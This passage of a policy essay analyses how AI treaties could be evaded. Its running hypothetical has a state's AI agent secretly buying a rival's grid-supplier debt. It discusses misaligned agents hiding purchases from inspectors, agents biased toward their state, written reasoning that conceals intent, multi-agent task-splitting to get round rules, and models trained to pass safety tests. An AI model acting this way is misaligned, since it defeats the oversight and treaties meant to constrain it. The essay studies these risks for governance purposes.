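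One solution is to infer the purpose from the conduct. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence (AI much more capable than people), whatever the developer intended. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. X and Y could similarly agree that any unreported purchase of an infrastructure supplier's debt counts as an attempt to gain leverage. An honest investor could avoid the presumption by reporting the purchase, and Y wouldn't have to find out who had decided on it.

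Whether a capable AI system would respect a ban by purpose depends on what it cares about. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that listing constraints without explaining their purpose encourages agents to look for loopholes, and that stating the purpose clearly guides them better. That helps an agent that is trying to comply, but a misaligned agent could understand the purpose and still treat the ban as an obstacle. If it was also good at legal argument, it might justify the purchase so well that no inspector could find the flaw. A loyal-but-lawless agent would care mainly about what Y could prove, and a purpose is harder to prove than an intrusion.

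### Changing what the state gains

Y can also try to make evasion less attractive to X, for example through a consultation body like the commission that handled disputes under SALT I. Under the draft in If Anyone Builds It, a state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. X can only clarify the matter once it has found out what happened. OpenAI needed four days to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents, so it would only just have met the second deadline.

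Reciprocal suspension means that Y stops keeping its promise until X complies again. That is a poor answer to the debt purchase, which breaks no promise, and suspension could encourage X to stop keeping its promise too. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties under an AI agreement, leaving reputation as their main reason to comply.

Shared benefits work better against evasion, because the parties can make them depend on conduct that the treaty doesn't forbid. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes an agreement that would give member states access to shared computing clusters, while states that stay out would lose access to AI chips and face import bans on their AI services. In the example, the supplier route is worth 5 more to X than public data. If access to shared computing is worth 8 to X, and there is a 70% chance that Y will notice X buying the debt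 and cut it off, X's expected loss is 5.6 and it doesn't buy the debt. If the chance is only 60%, the expected loss is 4.8 and X buys the debt.

These incentives can fail in two ways. X may expect to gain more from the most advanced AI than from any shared benefit, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought nobody could stop it in time. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that a state that is behind may also doubt that the leader will still share anything once the gap has grown.

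Like penalties, they have no effect on a misaligned agent. The forecasting agent wants the supplier's maintenance records whether or not X keeps its computing time. A loyal-but-lawless agent would take X's loss into account, but it could respond by hiding the purchase better. If it cut the chance of Y noticing from 70% to 30%, the expected loss would fall to 2.4, and the agent would buy the debt.

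### Agents that follow the treaty

The agents proposed in *Treaty-Following AI* would obey their state except where that meant breaching a named treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, such an agent could reason in writing through these steps:

1. It looks for anything in the goal, or in its plan for reaching it, that might conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant clause and works out the plausible ways to read it.
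3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal that the parties have set up, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates the chance that the action would be a breach, and compares this with a level of legal risk that the parties consider acceptable.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another way to reach the goal. Otherwise it can go ahead.

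Suppose X and Y accept a 5% risk of breach, and a minister tells X's agent to gain a hold over Y's grid. The agent refuses to break in. But if the treaty mentions only intrusion, the agent might estimate a 2% chance that buying the grid's debt is a breach, and buy it. If the treaty also says it aims to keep each state's infrastructure free from the other's control, the agent might estimate a 30% chance and refuse. The design therefore still needs a well-written treaty.

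The parties could write a much longer treaty than usual, because the agents could read all of it. It could set rules for particular data centres or undersea cables, and close loopholes that testers found in advance. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases, such as a debt purchase, before real ones arose. A full legal analysis before every action might take too many resources, so the agents could save it for doubtful cases.

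In theory this works against both threats. The agent refuses when a minister orders a forbidden act, and it doesn't choose the act on its own. Its refusal doesn't depend on a penalty, so it doesn't matter whether X or the agent would have gained from the act.

The agent may not actually be aligned to the treaty. An agent biased towards pleasing X, for example, might put the chance of a breach at 3% instead of 30%. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the proposal for assuming that an AI can "reflect" on legal issues and "reach a decision" to refuse. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision, and that training a model not to write down bad intentions can teach it to hide them. It also reports that AI-written submissions to a 2025 student competition in international law received average to superior scores, although the judges found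 their substantive analysis weak.

Teams of agents could get round the treaty even if each agent checked its own work. One might look for cheap debt, another find the creditors and a third negotiate. Each could decide that its own step was legal, even if all of them recognised that the combined result was illegal.

The proposal also fails if X doesn't run such agents, or runs others as well. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a commitment device is useful only if people use it, and that users may be able to get round it. X could keep unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre or at a company that was private only in name. Y would need to check which models X runs, and repeat the checks for each new version. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could regularly connect to a certified server that audited samples of their legal judgements, but X's secret agents would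 never connect to it.

Both conditions have to hold, so Y must be less sure of the two together than of either one. If Y is 90% sure that the treaty training worked and 70% sure that X has no other agents, and these are independent, Y can be only 63% sure that the treaty binds X's agents.

Commitments that work too well can also be dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI commitments could prevent recourse when the stakes are high, and could enable extortion and brinkmanship. If Y broke the treaty in a crisis, X wouldn't want its agents to keep obeying it. X would probably insist on a way to release them, which a minister could then use to evade the treaty.

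### Limiting what states build

X could avoid evasion by the AI itself by not building agents capable of it. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and further training of existing models above 10²³. States would have to report runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance, and an international agency could refuse them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth) would have to be in a monitored facility.

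Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed limit. Their version of the agreement would still let people use current AI, so X could keep the agents it already had, including the one that bought the debt. A limit on training prevents evasion only by agents that haven't been built yet, and the incidents of July 2026 involved existing agents.

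A state would still have a motive to cheat. If its rivals stopped training larger models and it secretly continued, it could gain a lead it would never have had in an open race. Scher and colleagues expect each party to want assurance that the others have no secret projects, and they make verification central to their agreement. If inspections and sanctions failed, the draft in *If Anyone Builds It* would allow other states to sabotage a banned project or destroy its hardware by military force.

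States could also build up to a limit on computing power, as they did with the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers. Finke points out that better algorithms and training data would keep improving AI under a fixed limit. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well, and lets the head of the agency change the limits immediately in an emergency. Such a change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's executive council approved it. By contrast, Britain, the United States and Japan took eight years to agree on a cap for their cruiser fleets.

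The rules for ending the agreement could also encourage evasion. Finke expects companies with money at stake to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for raising the limit, "irrespective of the intent behind it". If the limit rose once models passed a safety test, developers would have a reason to train models to pass it, even if that didn't make the models safer. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions.

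This remedy also has the greatest drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some new opportunities for authoritarian power. They accept these drawbacks to prevent human extinction, but a state that only wanted to protect its power grid might not.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Y may have to respond to the debt purchase before it knows who decided on it. If a minister ordered the purchase but Y treats it as a malfunction, Y might send engineers to help X retrain its agents. X would keep its hold over the supplier, and its agents would be better at carrying out the next order.

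If the agent made the purchase on its own but Y assumes X ordered it, Y might bar X's investors and end shared computing. X's ministers would lose both over a purchase they hadn't wanted, and they might retaliate or stop reporting incidents. The agent might still be running and already negotiating with another supplier. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that outsiders who can't tell whether an agent acted alone or on orders "might assume the worst in each case".

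The table gives each mistake an illustrative cost to Y.

| Y's response | If X ordered the purchase | If the agent acted alone |
|---|---|---|
| Helps X repair its agents | 30 | 0 |
| Punishes X | 0 | 20 |

With these costs, Y should punish X only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that X gave the order. In the Bayesian example, early disclosure left one official with an estimate of 20%, so helping would have an expected cost of 6 and punishing 16. The more suspicious official still put the chance at 58%, which makes the expected cost 17.4 for helping and 8.4 for punishing. Given their estimates, it would be sensible for the first official to help and the second to punish.

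### What to do before the cause is known

Y can avoid much of this risk by starting with measures that help in either case, such as stockpiling spare parts and finding a second supplier. If these measures reduced the value of X's leverage from 9 to 3, a minister would prefer public data, and so would an agent pursuing X's advantage. They wouldn't discourage the forecasting agent, which wants maintenance records, so Y would also have to ask the supplier to keep those records out of the agent's reach.

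Y could also ask X to suspend the agents involved, preserve their records and not use its rights as a creditor while the two states investigate. An innocent X would lose little by agreeing, and it could reverse these steps if the purchase turned out to be an ordinary investment. A guilty X would have to hold off using its leverage for a time or explain its refusal.

Other measures must be in place before anything happens, such as a duty to report purchases of infrastructure suppliers' debt and deadlines for answering questions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend inspections that start automatically when monitoring of computing power finds something unusual. They report that states tend not to demand a special inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally, so inspections that depend on an accusation may never happen. Automatic inspections would probably miss a small debt-buying operation,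 but they could reveal larger hidden deployments, whether a minister or a developer was responsible.

Verification also needs early work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that most of its proposed mechanisms are not yet technologically mature and will need substantial time for testing. If states wait for a serious incident to start, they may not have that time.

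Y can offer some technical help before it knows the cause. It could share tools that let X's officials see what their agents are doing, because these would help an honest government and do little for a dishonest one. It would be safer for Y to wait until it has good reason to think X didn't order the purchase before sharing methods that make agents better at carrying out long plans.
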